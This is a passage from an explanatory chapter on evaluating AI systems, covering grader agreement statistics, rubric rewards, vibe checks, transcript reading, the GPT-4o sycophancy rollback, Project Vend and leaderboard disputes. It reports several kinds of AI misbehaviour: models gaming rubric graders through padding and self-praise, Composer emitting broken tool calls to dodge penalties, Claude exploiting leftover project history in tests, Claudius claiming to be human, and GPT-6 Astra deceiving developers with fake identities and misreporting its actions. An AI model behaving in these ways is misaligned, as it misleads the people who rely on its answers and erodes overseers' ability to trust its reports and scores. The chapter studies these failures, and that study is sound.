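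### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement can make a useless grader look good. Physicians marked HealthBench's shared criteria as met 77% of the time, so a grader that marked everything as met would agree with them 77% of the time without reading a word. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both markers assigned marks at random in their usual proportions. For the grader that marks everything as met, both are 0.77, so kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1.

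HealthBench's physicians split on 22.5% of cases, and most cases had two markers, so they agreed on roughly 77.5%. Two physicians who each mark 77% of criteria as met would agree by chance in $0.77^2 + 0.23^2$, or 64.6%, of cases. Correcting for chance gives a kappa of about 0.36, which is much weaker agreement than the raw figure implies.

Kappa can also differ greatly between graders with similar raw agreement. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) used a model grader to judge whether AI systems supported or undermined users' well-being in simulated conversations. A majority of expert reviewers agreed with the grader in 83.3% of cases. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians judged whether AI models had answered clinical questions correctly, and agreed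 with one another 84.1% of the time. Borgohain and Mariathas had three AI models sort HealthBench's criteria by type, with 80% agreement.

| Who agreed | Raw agreement | Agreement by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts and the grader in ImpactBench | 83.3% | 50% | 0.67 |
| Physicians in the German study | 84.1% | about 59% | 0.61 |
| Three AI models sorting criteria | 80% | 65% | 0.43 |
| HealthBench's physicians | about 77.5% | 64.6% | about 0.36 |

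In the German study, raw agreement and kappa differed most for two small models that got fewer than one answer in five right. Two physicians who mark almost every answer as wrong will agree often, even if they disagree about which few are right.

To judge whether a grader is good enough, a developer needs to compare its kappa with how well experts agree with each other on the same answers. That comparison depends on which experts the developer asks. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, compared its grader with two groups of physicians, one mostly residents and the other mostly senior doctors, on 82,500 decisions that weren't used to build the grader. The grader's macro F1 was 0.844 against one group and 0.808 against the other.

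### Forum AI's graders for news reporting

Questions about the news seldom have a reference answer, so a grader has to apply editorial standards. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Forum AI builds graders for AI answers about news and politics. All five authors work with the company, and two also hold posts at Stanford and the University of Washington.

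Forum AI starts by interviewing senior people from fields such as intelligence, journalism and law. Interviewers show them actual AI answers and ask what they noticed and what would have changed their minds. A small group turns recurring patterns in these interviews into written standards, then revises the standards until outside experts can apply them consistently. Other experts use the final version to label a set of answers, and a senior expert settles disagreements. Engineers then adjust an automated grader until it either reproduces these labels about as well as a second expert would or stops improving. They keep the standards fixed meanwhile, so that nobody can make the grader look accurate by changing what it is supposed to measure.

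The grader assigns each citation to one of six source types, such as scholarly or commercial, and flags state-controlled outlets. For neutrality, the experts settled on a flowchart that begins with what the user asked. If someone asks for the best arguments for a tax cut, a one-sided answer is acceptable and a refusal counts as a failure. If a question contains a false premise, the answer should correct it.

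Forum AI measures agreement between experts with Krippendorff's alpha, which is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. It works for any number of markers. The company aims for an alpha of at least 0.67 between experts and an F1 above 0.70 for the grader. The results below come from test sets of about 100 to 160 items that the engineers did not use for tuning.

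| Judgement | Two experts (alpha) | Grader against settled labels (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| State-controlled outlet | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Neutral answer | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Direction of political lean | 0.65 | 0.79 |

Goldfarb and colleagues then asked two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to build source graders from a short task description and unlabelled examples. Forum AI's grader agreed with the experts on which sources were bad with a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.30 for Codex's grader and 0.03 for Claude Code's. The researchers conclude that capable models can't recover expert standards without expert input.

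The comparison supports a narrower conclusion because the two agents were never given the experts' definition of a bad source, which included commercial, informal and state-controlled outlets. Their graders may have failed because they used a different but reasonable definition. A fairer test would give a plain model the written standards and measure how much the later calibration adds. Forum AI plans experiments to separate such contributions.

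The grader was also much weaker on whole answers than on single citations. Its scores for the overall sourcing of an answer had a rank correlation of only 0.37 with the experts' scores. This figure matters more than the F1 of 0.97 for spotting state-controlled outlets, because a developer choosing between two models needs good judgements of whole answers. The grading of factual accuracy, the third quality the company wants to grade, has not yet been validated.

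### Gains from training on rubric scores

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI trained a 7-billion-parameter model with rubric scores as the reward. Rubrics written by physicians were scarce, so they had stronger AI models write 7 to 20 criteria for each question, usually from a reference answer. In the best version, the grader read the whole rubric and gave one overall score instead of adding up points. The resulting model scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench and 7% higher on GPQA, in relative terms, than a model trained on 1-to-10 scores given without a rubric.

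A smaller experiment compared sources of criteria. The team trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Examples of expert answers to imitate | 20.4% |
| Grader's overall mark, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Grader's overall mark, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
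| Physicians' own rubric | 34.8% |

Model-written rubrics worked about as well as the physicians' own, provided the model had a good answer to start from. This could save experts a lot of time. However, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the final HealthBench answers, so some of the gain may come from learning to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. The smaller gain on GPQA is more convincing because its multiple-choice questions have known answers.

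Rubrics can also supplement automatic checks. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which combining rubric rewards for open questions with checkable rewards for closed ones outperformed using either alone.

### Exploits of the grader and of the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues, also at Scale AI, tested the same grader, GPT-4o-mini, against a panel of three stronger models. Every 25 training steps, they measured the share of the trained model's newly earned credits that all three panel members rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini reached its highest HealthBench score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the score of the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still rising at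 the end of training.

The wrongly awarded credits fell into three groups of similar size, illustrated here with the stroke rubric. In the first, the grader accepts a reply that meets only part of a criterion, such as one that calls for an ambulance but not for noting the time. In the second, the grader credits something the reply never states, such as inferring a mention of stroke from the advice. In the third, the grader accepts a vague remark in place of a specific instruction, such as one about keeping the patient comfortable when the criterion forbids food and drink. Both graders made these errors in almost the same proportions, but the weak one made about seven times as many.

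A better grader can't make up for an incomplete rubric. After training with the strong grader on medical questions, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions, but without the rubric the same judges preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

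The economics of divided effort predicts this outcome. Criteria that reward including something carried 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, and those that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. The model earned points by writing longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. HealthBench's rubrics are less lopsided, with shares of 76.1% and 22.5%. The exact sizes of the changes are uncertain because the judges were AI models and each setting had only one training run, but the direction was the same for all three judges.

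Models can also learn to exploit a grader's biases during training. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a bonus to the reward whenever an answer praised itself. A small model's HealthBench score rose from 42.8 to 47.4 after training with the ordinary grader, but fell to 36.1 after training with the bonus. Real graders have subtler biases, and in two of the eight settings the model never learned to exploit the planted one. But developers have reported self-praise, flattery and padding in ordinary training runs.

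### Errors that no criterion anticipates

Under the stroke rubric, a reply with a dangerous dose of some other drug would lose no points, because no criterion mentions it. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how common such gaps are. They took AI answers to benchmark questions and added one medical error to each, such as a wrong dose or a missed drug interaction, without changing anything else. Clinicians reviewed 117 of the altered answers, and in about 80% of their reviews, they judged that the error could change a diagnosis or treatment.

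The most common result was no change in score. Farrow and colleagues measured how often the original answer scored higher than the altered one, counting ties as half, so a rubric that detected no errors would get 0.5. The result was 0.599 for HealthBench and close to 0.5 for HealthBench Professional. Professional averages about two criteria per question, compared with eleven for HealthBench, so its rubrics are less likely to mention the fact that an error alters. Dose errors were among the hardest to detect, although the clinicians agreed that they were serious.

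Adding criteria for known types of error helped, but it also led the grader to flag genuine studies as fabricated. Checking each claim against web searches caught about 78% of the planted errors in a sample where the rubric had shown no difference between the original and altered answers. This method also flagged something in 55.3% of the original answers, and nobody established how many of those flags were correct. For now, a high HealthBench score is good evidence that answers include what physicians asked for, but it does little to show that they are free of dangerous mistakes.

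### Does a frozen rubric become another benchmark?

HealthBench has fixed questions and rubrics, so it is itself a benchmark. It measures qualities that prewritten tests can't, but developers who train against it should expect it to become a less useful measure, as benchmarks usually do. They can try to slow this decline by updating the criteria, checking scores against unseen expert marks and recalibrating the grader.

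Replacing test questions makes it harder to fit a system to them, but it also makes scores from different years harder to compare. As a compromise, Forum AI keeps about 65% of its test questions stable, replaces the rest over time, and publishes none of them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random part of each rubric at every training step, and hiding 30 to 50% worked best. A stronger grader scored the resulting models higher on unfamiliar benchmarks. Hiding criteria makes each one harder to exploit but doesn't add any that the experts forgot. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for poor answers that would get full marks, then revises the rubric to fix missing or badly worded criteria.

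Unseen expert marks show whether the grader still applies the rubric correctly. But if the experts use the same rubric, they will overlook the same faults as the grader, so their marks won't reveal what the rubric omits. Mahmoud and colleagues found the decline in overall quality only when they removed the rubric. Developers should therefore also ask experts which of two answers is better overall, as in blind reviews of finished work. They also need a fair number of marks. With 150 answers, a measured agreement of 85% has a margin of error of about 6 points, which is small enough to detect a badly exploited grader but too large to detect a slow drift.

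Recalibration has to use answers from the current model, since training may have produced kinds of answer that didn't appear when engineers tuned the grader. Between rounds of expert marking, Mahmoud and colleagues use a warning sign that doesn't require experts. They show the model the rubric, let it write answers, and calculate how much less likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns to meet the criteria without seeing them. Under the weak grader, the gap stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of when the panel's scores peaked, while the training reward kept rising.

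These measures work better against a grader's mistakes than against a rubric's omissions. Experts writing criteria in advance can list what a good answer should contain much more easily than all the ways it could go wrong. The experts who review the retrained model's answers must therefore be free to object to faults that no criterion mentions.

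## Hands-on testing and reading of transcripts

In hands-on testing, people converse freely with a new model before its release. In transcript reading, they read full records of what a model was asked, wrote and did. Both methods start only from how the system behaves, whereas an expert who grades answers against a rubric, or decides whether to accept a patch, answers a question that the developer chose in advance. The two methods produce descriptions, which become numbers only if someone sorts and counts them.

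### Conversations with a new model

Before OpenAI launches a new ChatGPT model, staff experts spend a lot of time talking to it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes these testers as experienced model designers who are well versed in the Model Spec, the company's published statement of how its models should behave. The sessions, which staff call "vibe checks", are meant to catch problems that automated tests and A/B tests miss. The testers judge whether the model comes across as helpful and respectful, which OpenAI accepts is partly a matter of taste.

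A tester can follow up on an odd reply, which a fixed test can't do. If the model praises a poor business plan, the tester can offer a worse one and see whether the praise continues.

Testers' own reactions can also raise questions worth studying. In 2024, OpenAI gave outside testers early access to a more humanlike voice for ChatGPT. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that the testers thanked the chatbot more often than usual and told it "I'll miss you" when the testing ended. The new voice led OpenAI to study its users' emotional well-being for the first time, with researchers at MIT. In a month-long study of 981 people, the voice made no difference to well-being, but the people who used ChatGPT the most had the worst outcomes on average.

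### Sorting failures into groups

Reading transcripts is more systematic than hands-on testing. In *AI Evals*, Husain and Shankar describe a procedure they have taught to more than 5,000 engineers and product managers. Someone who knows the field and the users reads a varied set of transcripts and notes, in their own words, anything that makes the product less useful. In a long transcript, the reader can stop at the first failure, because later ones often follow from it. The reader then groups similar notes and counts the notes in each group. The reader continues until new transcripts reveal no new kinds of failure.

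The table shows how this might look for an online shop's support agent. The problems are adapted from Husain and Shankar's examples, and the counts are invented.

| Reader's note | Group | Transcripts out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Confirms that the parcel has shipped but gives no tracking link | Missing delivery details | 14 |
| Follows the refund policy, but passing the customer to a human is tedious | Frustrating handover | 9 |
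| Announces that an order is cancelled before the cancellation has gone through | Premature claim of success | 4 |

The link may be missing because the agent has no way to look one up, not because of a fault in the model. Husain and Shankar want readers to record such problems anyway and look for causes later. They also advise against writing a detailed rubric before reading, because readers who are checking items on a list tend to overlook everything else, and because their idea of a good answer changes as they see more examples. A rubric might easily have missed the handover problem, for example, since the agent did what the policy required.

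Husain and Shankar suggest starting with a pool of about 100 transcripts. They recommend that a person read at least 30 before using an AI agent, so that the agent's guesses don't influence what the person notices. The agent can then search the remaining transcripts for similar failures, and the person accepts or rejects each suggestion. A targeted search finds more examples of a fault, but the resulting counts can't be used to estimate how common the fault is. That requires a random sample, and even then an estimate based on a small count is imprecise. If 4 of 100 random transcripts contain a premature claim of success, the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 10%.

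Developers also read transcripts, which show how the model reached its answers, to check whether a benchmark score means what it appears to mean. Anthropic doesn't take such scores at face value until someone has looked into the test's details and read some of the transcripts. This can expose faulty grading, such as the errors that lowered Claude's score on CORE-Bench. It can also expose undeserved passes, as in some internal tests where Claude gained an unfair advantage by looking through the project history left over from earlier attempts.

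### How many transcripts are enough

If a fault occurs in a share $p$ of all transcripts, the chance that a random sample of $n$ contains at least one example is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If a fault appears in 2% of transcripts, someone who reads a random sample of 50 has a $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or about 64%, chance of seeing it at least once. They would miss it about one time in three.

| Transcripts read | Fault in 10% | Fault in 2% | Fault in 1% | Fault in 0.1% |
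|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 96% | 45% | 26% | 3% |
| 50 | 99% | 64% | 39% | 5% |
| 100 | over 99% | 87% | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | over 99% | over 99% | 95% | 26% |

A reader needs roughly $3/p$ transcripts to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs in a fraction $p$ of them, or 150 transcripts for a fault that occurs in 2%. Reading is therefore an efficient way to find common faults but not rare ones, however serious they are. After the release of GPT-5, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. An analyst would have to check the conversations of about 4,300 random users to have a 95% chance of including one of them.

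The formula also assumes that the reader recognises every example of a fault. A tired reader who notices the 2% fault only half the time has a 39% chance of finding it in 50 transcripts. Anthropic lists time, fatigue and differences between readers among the method's weaknesses. Husain and Shankar suggest, as a minimum, spending half an hour on 20 to 50 outputs after each significant change. That allows 36 to 90 seconds for each, which is enough for a short answer but not for the record of an agent that worked for hours.

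### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, while preparing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, OpenAI had to decide whether to trust its testers or its metrics. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and others involved the chatbot's memory and fresher data.

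OpenAI's engineers built many candidate versions, kept the few that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and tried these on a small share of users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. Its results on OpenAI's fixed test sets, including those for behaviour, also generally looked good.

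Some expert testers thought HH felt slightly off. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with extravagant language. This is sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI had instructed models to avoid it in the Model Spec, but had no test for it in its launch process. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

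OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update, mainly because the users who had tried the model liked it. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, finds this unsurprising. Researchers are trained to trust what they can measure, and with so many favourable measurements it is easy to assume that nothing important is missing.

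The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained right away that ChatGPT was flattering them absurdly. When one mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", it answered that the idea had potential. The update also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour can raise safety concerns, for example about mental health. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

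In its early assessment, OpenAI concluded that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs ratings probably made this worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Testing each change separately could not have revealed an effect that depended on the combination.

The rollback removed the worst version, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version it restored, GG, from late March, was sycophantic too. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

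In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the rollback, OpenAI promised more ways for users to test models before deployment. In a fuller account on 2 May, it said it would also treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, relying on qualitative signals if necessary, even when A/B tests looked good.

### What the testers' warning proves

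The testers noticed before launch that something was wrong, while the fixed tests and the A/B tests had favorable results. Accounts differ on how precisely the testers identified the fault. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had created a channel on Slack, the company's messaging system, to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts may be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results.

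A complaint that a model flatters users is easy to check, while a feeling that it is off gives the people in charge little to investigate. To check for flattery, OpenAI staff could have given HH and GG the same hundred bad business ideas and counted how often each version approved.

A developer also can't judge from one correct warning how far to trust the next, because that depends on how often testers object to good models. Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault that the metrics miss, and testers object to 80% of those. If they also object to 30% of the good updates, they will object to 35 updates in every hundred, and only 8 of those objections (23%) will be right. If they object to only 5% of the good updates, 64% of their objections will be right.

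OpenAI has published no such record, and there are reasons to expect false alarms. Lambert observes that models often seem odd during AI development, and that it can be very hard to tell what is wrong with them, or whether anything is. He asks whether the withdrawn GPT-4o was a better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate. A developer who blocked every model that felt strange to someone would hold back some improvements.

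The testers may also have missed GG's sycophancy a month earlier. GG reached users, and neither OpenAI nor the Times investigation records what the testers thought of it.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of messages, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and its replacement 0.052, where lower is better. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic answers became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. The A/B results are more convincing because the training had directly rewarded low sycophancy scores on conversations similar to those in the fixed set. By October 2025 the company had added more test sets, including one for emotional reliance on the chatbot, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5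 System Card*.

These tests close the specific gap that let HH through. It is harder to establish whether OpenAI would now stop a launch over an impression. The nearest public case came on 28 September 2026, when the company dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. It said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, names two evaluations on which the model did worse than its predecessor. They tested whether the model stays within its authorisation and whether it reports its own actions accurately.

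OpenAI therefore gave up a launch because of a model's behaviour, just before its annual developer event, which is consistent with half of the promise. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) gives the company credit for this but argues that such decisions should not be left to it. However, the test results were bad in this case, whereas the decision of April 2025 was difficult because they were good. OpenAI is not publicly known to have blocked a launch in that situation. Such cases may exist, since a company has little reason to announce that it delayed a model nobody was expecting.

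### Agents left to run a real task

Conversations with a chatbot are usually short, so a developer who wants to learn how an agent behaves over weeks can give it a real job and describe what happens. In 2025 Anthropic and the company Andon Labs put Claude 3.7 Sonnet in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, was told to make a profit from products it could buy from wholesalers and warned that it would be bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, according to instructions quoted in a blog post by the programmer Simon Willison (Willison, in *Project Vend*). It could search the web, keep notes and talk to customers on Slack.

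Anthropic's *Project Vend* presents its results as a performance review and concludes that "we would not hire Claudius". Claudius, the AI agent, was good at finding suppliers but lost money. Staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes well below cost, and it once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

For the second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025), the team used newer models and changed the set-up in response to these failures. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for an item. One of the most effective changes was requiring it to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. The business now rarely had a week with a loss.

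The shop also gained a second agent that acted as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the executive also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, and it approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for each one it refused. It sometimes spent the night exchanging messages with Claudius about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic concluded that the shop may have become profitable in spite of its executive.

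Other incidents involved situations that few people would think to test. Both agents were ready to agree a fixed price for onions to be delivered in January, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security guard for less than California's minimum wage. During a vote on the executive's name, it announced that a member of staff had been elected to the job. Anthropic suspects that many of the problems arose because training had made the models too eager to help, a cause that profit figures alone would not have suggested.

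They also can't show which change helped most. The team altered the model, tools and instructions during the same months. Employees also grew tired of pressing for discounts, so part of the improvement may have come from easier customers. When their attempts to trick the shopkeeper became less frequent, Anthropic handed it to reporters at the Wall Street Journal, who found new ways to get things for free.

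Simulations are cheaper and safer than a real shop, but a model may recognise them. In September 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute described how GPT-6 Astra had behaved in simulated software projects. According to Jackson, the model created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. A developer can learn far more from such details than from a failure rate. But the model often appeared to know that it was in a simulation, so there is some doubt about what it would do elsewhere. Using a shop with real stock and customers reduces that doubt, though nobody could responsibly test attacks on real software this way.

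### Subjective and hard to repeat

Willison (2025) took OpenAI's account of its vibe checks as further evidence that the AI industry "runs on 'vibes'". Another tester might have liked HH, and another office might have bought different things from Claudius. An outsider can't check either result by rerunning the trial, as they could with a benchmark.

Developers can repeat some open-ended trials. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, AI agents bought and sold belongings on behalf of employees, and nobody intervened once trading had begun. Anthropic ran four versions of this market at the same time. Employees exchanged goods based on the results of one, and the other three were only for study. An event that occurs in all four markets is unlikely to be an accident of one negotiation. Four runs is still a small sample, and this approach would be much harder with a shop that has one fridge and the same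 customers for months.

Two people can read the same sample of transcripts separately and compare notes. Husain and Shankar prefer to give one expert the final say, which keeps the judgements consistent but means the list of failures reflects that person's blind spots. Having a second person read part of the sample would reveal some of those blind spots with modest extra effort.

A developer can also turn a description of a fault into a test, as OpenAI did with sycophancy. A few examples may be enough if a simple rule can detect the fault, such as a cancellation announced too early. If detecting it takes judgement, Husain and Shankar recommend having an expert label 100 to 200 examples before trusting an automated grader. Other people can then repeat the test, but it covers only the fault already described.

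None of this shows whether testers' impressions are reliable. To check, a developer could have testers try the old and new versions without knowing which is which, and write down their objections before seeing any scores. It could then compare those objections with what happened after launch. Testing only major releases would produce this evidence slowly. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and even if testers had passed five good updates without a false alarm, their underlying false-alarm rate could still be as high as 45%. Blind tests of the many candidate versions behind each release would provide more data, but only about faults that a later measurement can confirm.

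## User feedback as a measure and as a reward

A released product gives its developer feedback from far more people than any team of testers could. Cursor's code-completion feature, Tab, handles over 400 million requests a day, and the company records which suggestions users accept. Developers can use such feedback to choose between versions of a system or as a reward in training. Users try the system on their own work, which no test set fully reproduces. However, they can judge only what they notice, and they usually judge it immediately.

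### Ratings, votes and behaviour

| Signal | What the developer records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | A thumbs up or down on one answer | Few people rate, and their standards differ |
| Vote | Which of two answers a user prefers | The user may not check either answer |
| Behaviour | Whether a user keeps an edit, downloads a file or sends an annoyed reply | The developer has to guess the reason |

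Arena, formerly LMArena, combines several of these signals to rank AI agents. It records whether users press an approve or disapprove button, whether their messages contain more praise than complaint, and whether the agent acts on their corrections. It also counts technical errors, such as calls to tools that don't exist. It assigns models to sessions at random, so a model can't score well just because people with easy tasks chose it.

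Scoring behaviour requires a rule for what to count, and the rule can be wrong. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes a score for how well agents respond to correction. Until September 2026, the score counted only the turns after a user had corrected something. An agent that made ten mistakes and fixed nine would have scored higher than one that made a single mistake and failed to fix it. Arena now scores every turn it can judge, so an agent also gets credit for being right the first time.

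### From votes to a score

Votes need a different calculation because each one compares only two models. A simple win rate would favour a model that happened to meet weak opponents. Chatbot Arena, the company's original leaderboard, uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model one score $s$ and predicts the result of a comparison from the difference:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(s_B - s_A)/400}}$$

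Suppose models A, B and C have scores of 1240, 1120 and 1000. The formula predicts that A beats B in 67% of votes, B beats C in 67%, and A beats C in 80%, even if no voter has compared A and C directly. In practice, a computer starts with the recorded votes and searches for the scores that make them most likely.

A single score per model can't represent a cycle in which model A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. Such a cycle could occur if voters asked different kinds of questions in each pairing. The method also assumes that the votes are a fair sample of each model's results.

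Scores based on few votes are noisy. A model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear on the leaderboard. With 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the 95% margin of error on its score is about ±22 points. A 22-point lead means winning only 53% of votes, so a developer needs many more than 1,000 votes to detect a small improvement.

### The dispute over private testing

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined 2 million Chatbot Arena votes on 243 models. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard. They found that some companies tested many unreleased versions of their models under anonymous names and published only the score of the version they chose. Meta tested 27 in the month before it released Llama 4. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4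 entry was a version customised for human preference.

Publishing the best of several noisy scores inflates the result, but the size of the effect is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper gives inconsistent figures, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in a summary box and about 50 points from 20 versions in the main text. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that these gains depend on how widely the simulated versions differed, and that the researchers chose this spread arbitrarily. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

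A rough calculation supports the lower figure if the versions are equally good. With 3,000 votes, the standard error of a score is about 6 points, so the highest of 50 scores would be about 14 points too high on average. If the versions differ in quality, the highest score will be higher still, but part of that gain is real because the company has found a version that people prefer.

Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069. LMArena replied that the margins of error overlap, and a gap of 17 points is indeed ordinary noise. But four other models ranked between the two copies, so a company that published only the higher score would have gained four places by luck.

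Private testing also lets companies collect more of users' questions. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. A model can therefore improve on one kind of question without becoming much better in general. LMArena points out that Arena-Hard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the experiment doesn't show the same gain in human votes.

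The two sides also disagree on whether fitting a model to voters' preferences is a problem. According to The Decoder, LMArena said that if early testing helps models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". That is true to the extent that people vote for the answers that serve them best.

Since September 2025, Arena has marked a model's score as preliminary if the model was tested anonymously before its release, until enough new votes arrive. The new votes remove the part of the winning version's score that was due to luck. This rule is broader than LMArena's original promise, which covered only cases with more than ten versions in testing. The company also publishes a list of retired models, which Singh and colleagues had asked for. But Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), its policy as of April, still lets companies test several versions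 privately and withdraw them, so the unsuccessful versions remain secret.

Arena has also found faults in the votes. It now removes votes from people whose voting patterns are statistically abnormal. In May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons. It found that users in these chats favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley–Terry calculation to separate its effect from the models' scores.

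### Accepted suggestions as a reward

A vote on a leaderboard usually influences a developer's choice between finished versions. Cursor uses feedback more directly, by training on what its users do. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain this with a simplified reward for Tab, which suggests the programmer's next edit. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

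$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore gets more reward by making a suggestion when $p$ is above 25% and by showing nothing when it is below. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and other factors. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so users accepted about as many suggestions as before with fewer interruptions.

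Acceptance can still be a poor target. GitHub originally tuned its Copilot assistant for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company now also measures how many characters of accepted suggestions stay in the code. An early version of its reinforcement learning instead produced long completions with too many comments, so GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary comments.

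### Cursor's five-hour training cycle

In March 2026 Cursor described a similar method for Composer, its coding agent, which can read files, run commands and edit a whole project. Cursor trains Composer mainly in simulated coding environments. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that simulating the computer is much easier than simulating the person who gives the instructions and reacts to the results. Training on real sessions avoids having to simulate that person.

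Each cycle takes about five hours:

1. Users work with the current version, and Cursor collects billions of tokens (pieces of text) from their sessions.
2. Software converts the users' reactions into rewards.
3. The training algorithm uses these rewards to update the model.
4. Cursor runs the new version on its test suites, including CursorBench, to look for regressions.
5. If the results are good, the new version goes to users and the cycle starts again.

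Speed matters because the training method works best on data from the current model. Data from an older version are less reliable evidence of which changes the current one needs. Even with fresh data, the rewards are noisy, so Cursor needs large batches to make progress. Cursor also uses benchmarks so that it can block a bad update before users receive it.

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test:

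| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits that stay in the code | +2.28% |
| Users who send a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

The company published these figures about its own product without sample sizes or margins of error. If they are relative changes, a keep rate of 80% would rise to 81.8%, and 100 dissatisfied follow-ups would fall to about 97. These gains are modest, but they could accumulate in a process that repeats several times a day. The three measures also overlap, since a faster answer may make users less annoyed.

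### Two ways around a bad score

Composer sometimes writes a tool call, such as an instruction to open a file, in a form that the software can't carry out. Cursor originally dropped these cases from the training data, so the model learned to produce broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

Suppose it has a 30% chance of completing a task, with a reward of +1 for success and −1 for failure. The expected rewards are:

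| Choice | With broken calls dropped | With broken calls scored as failures |
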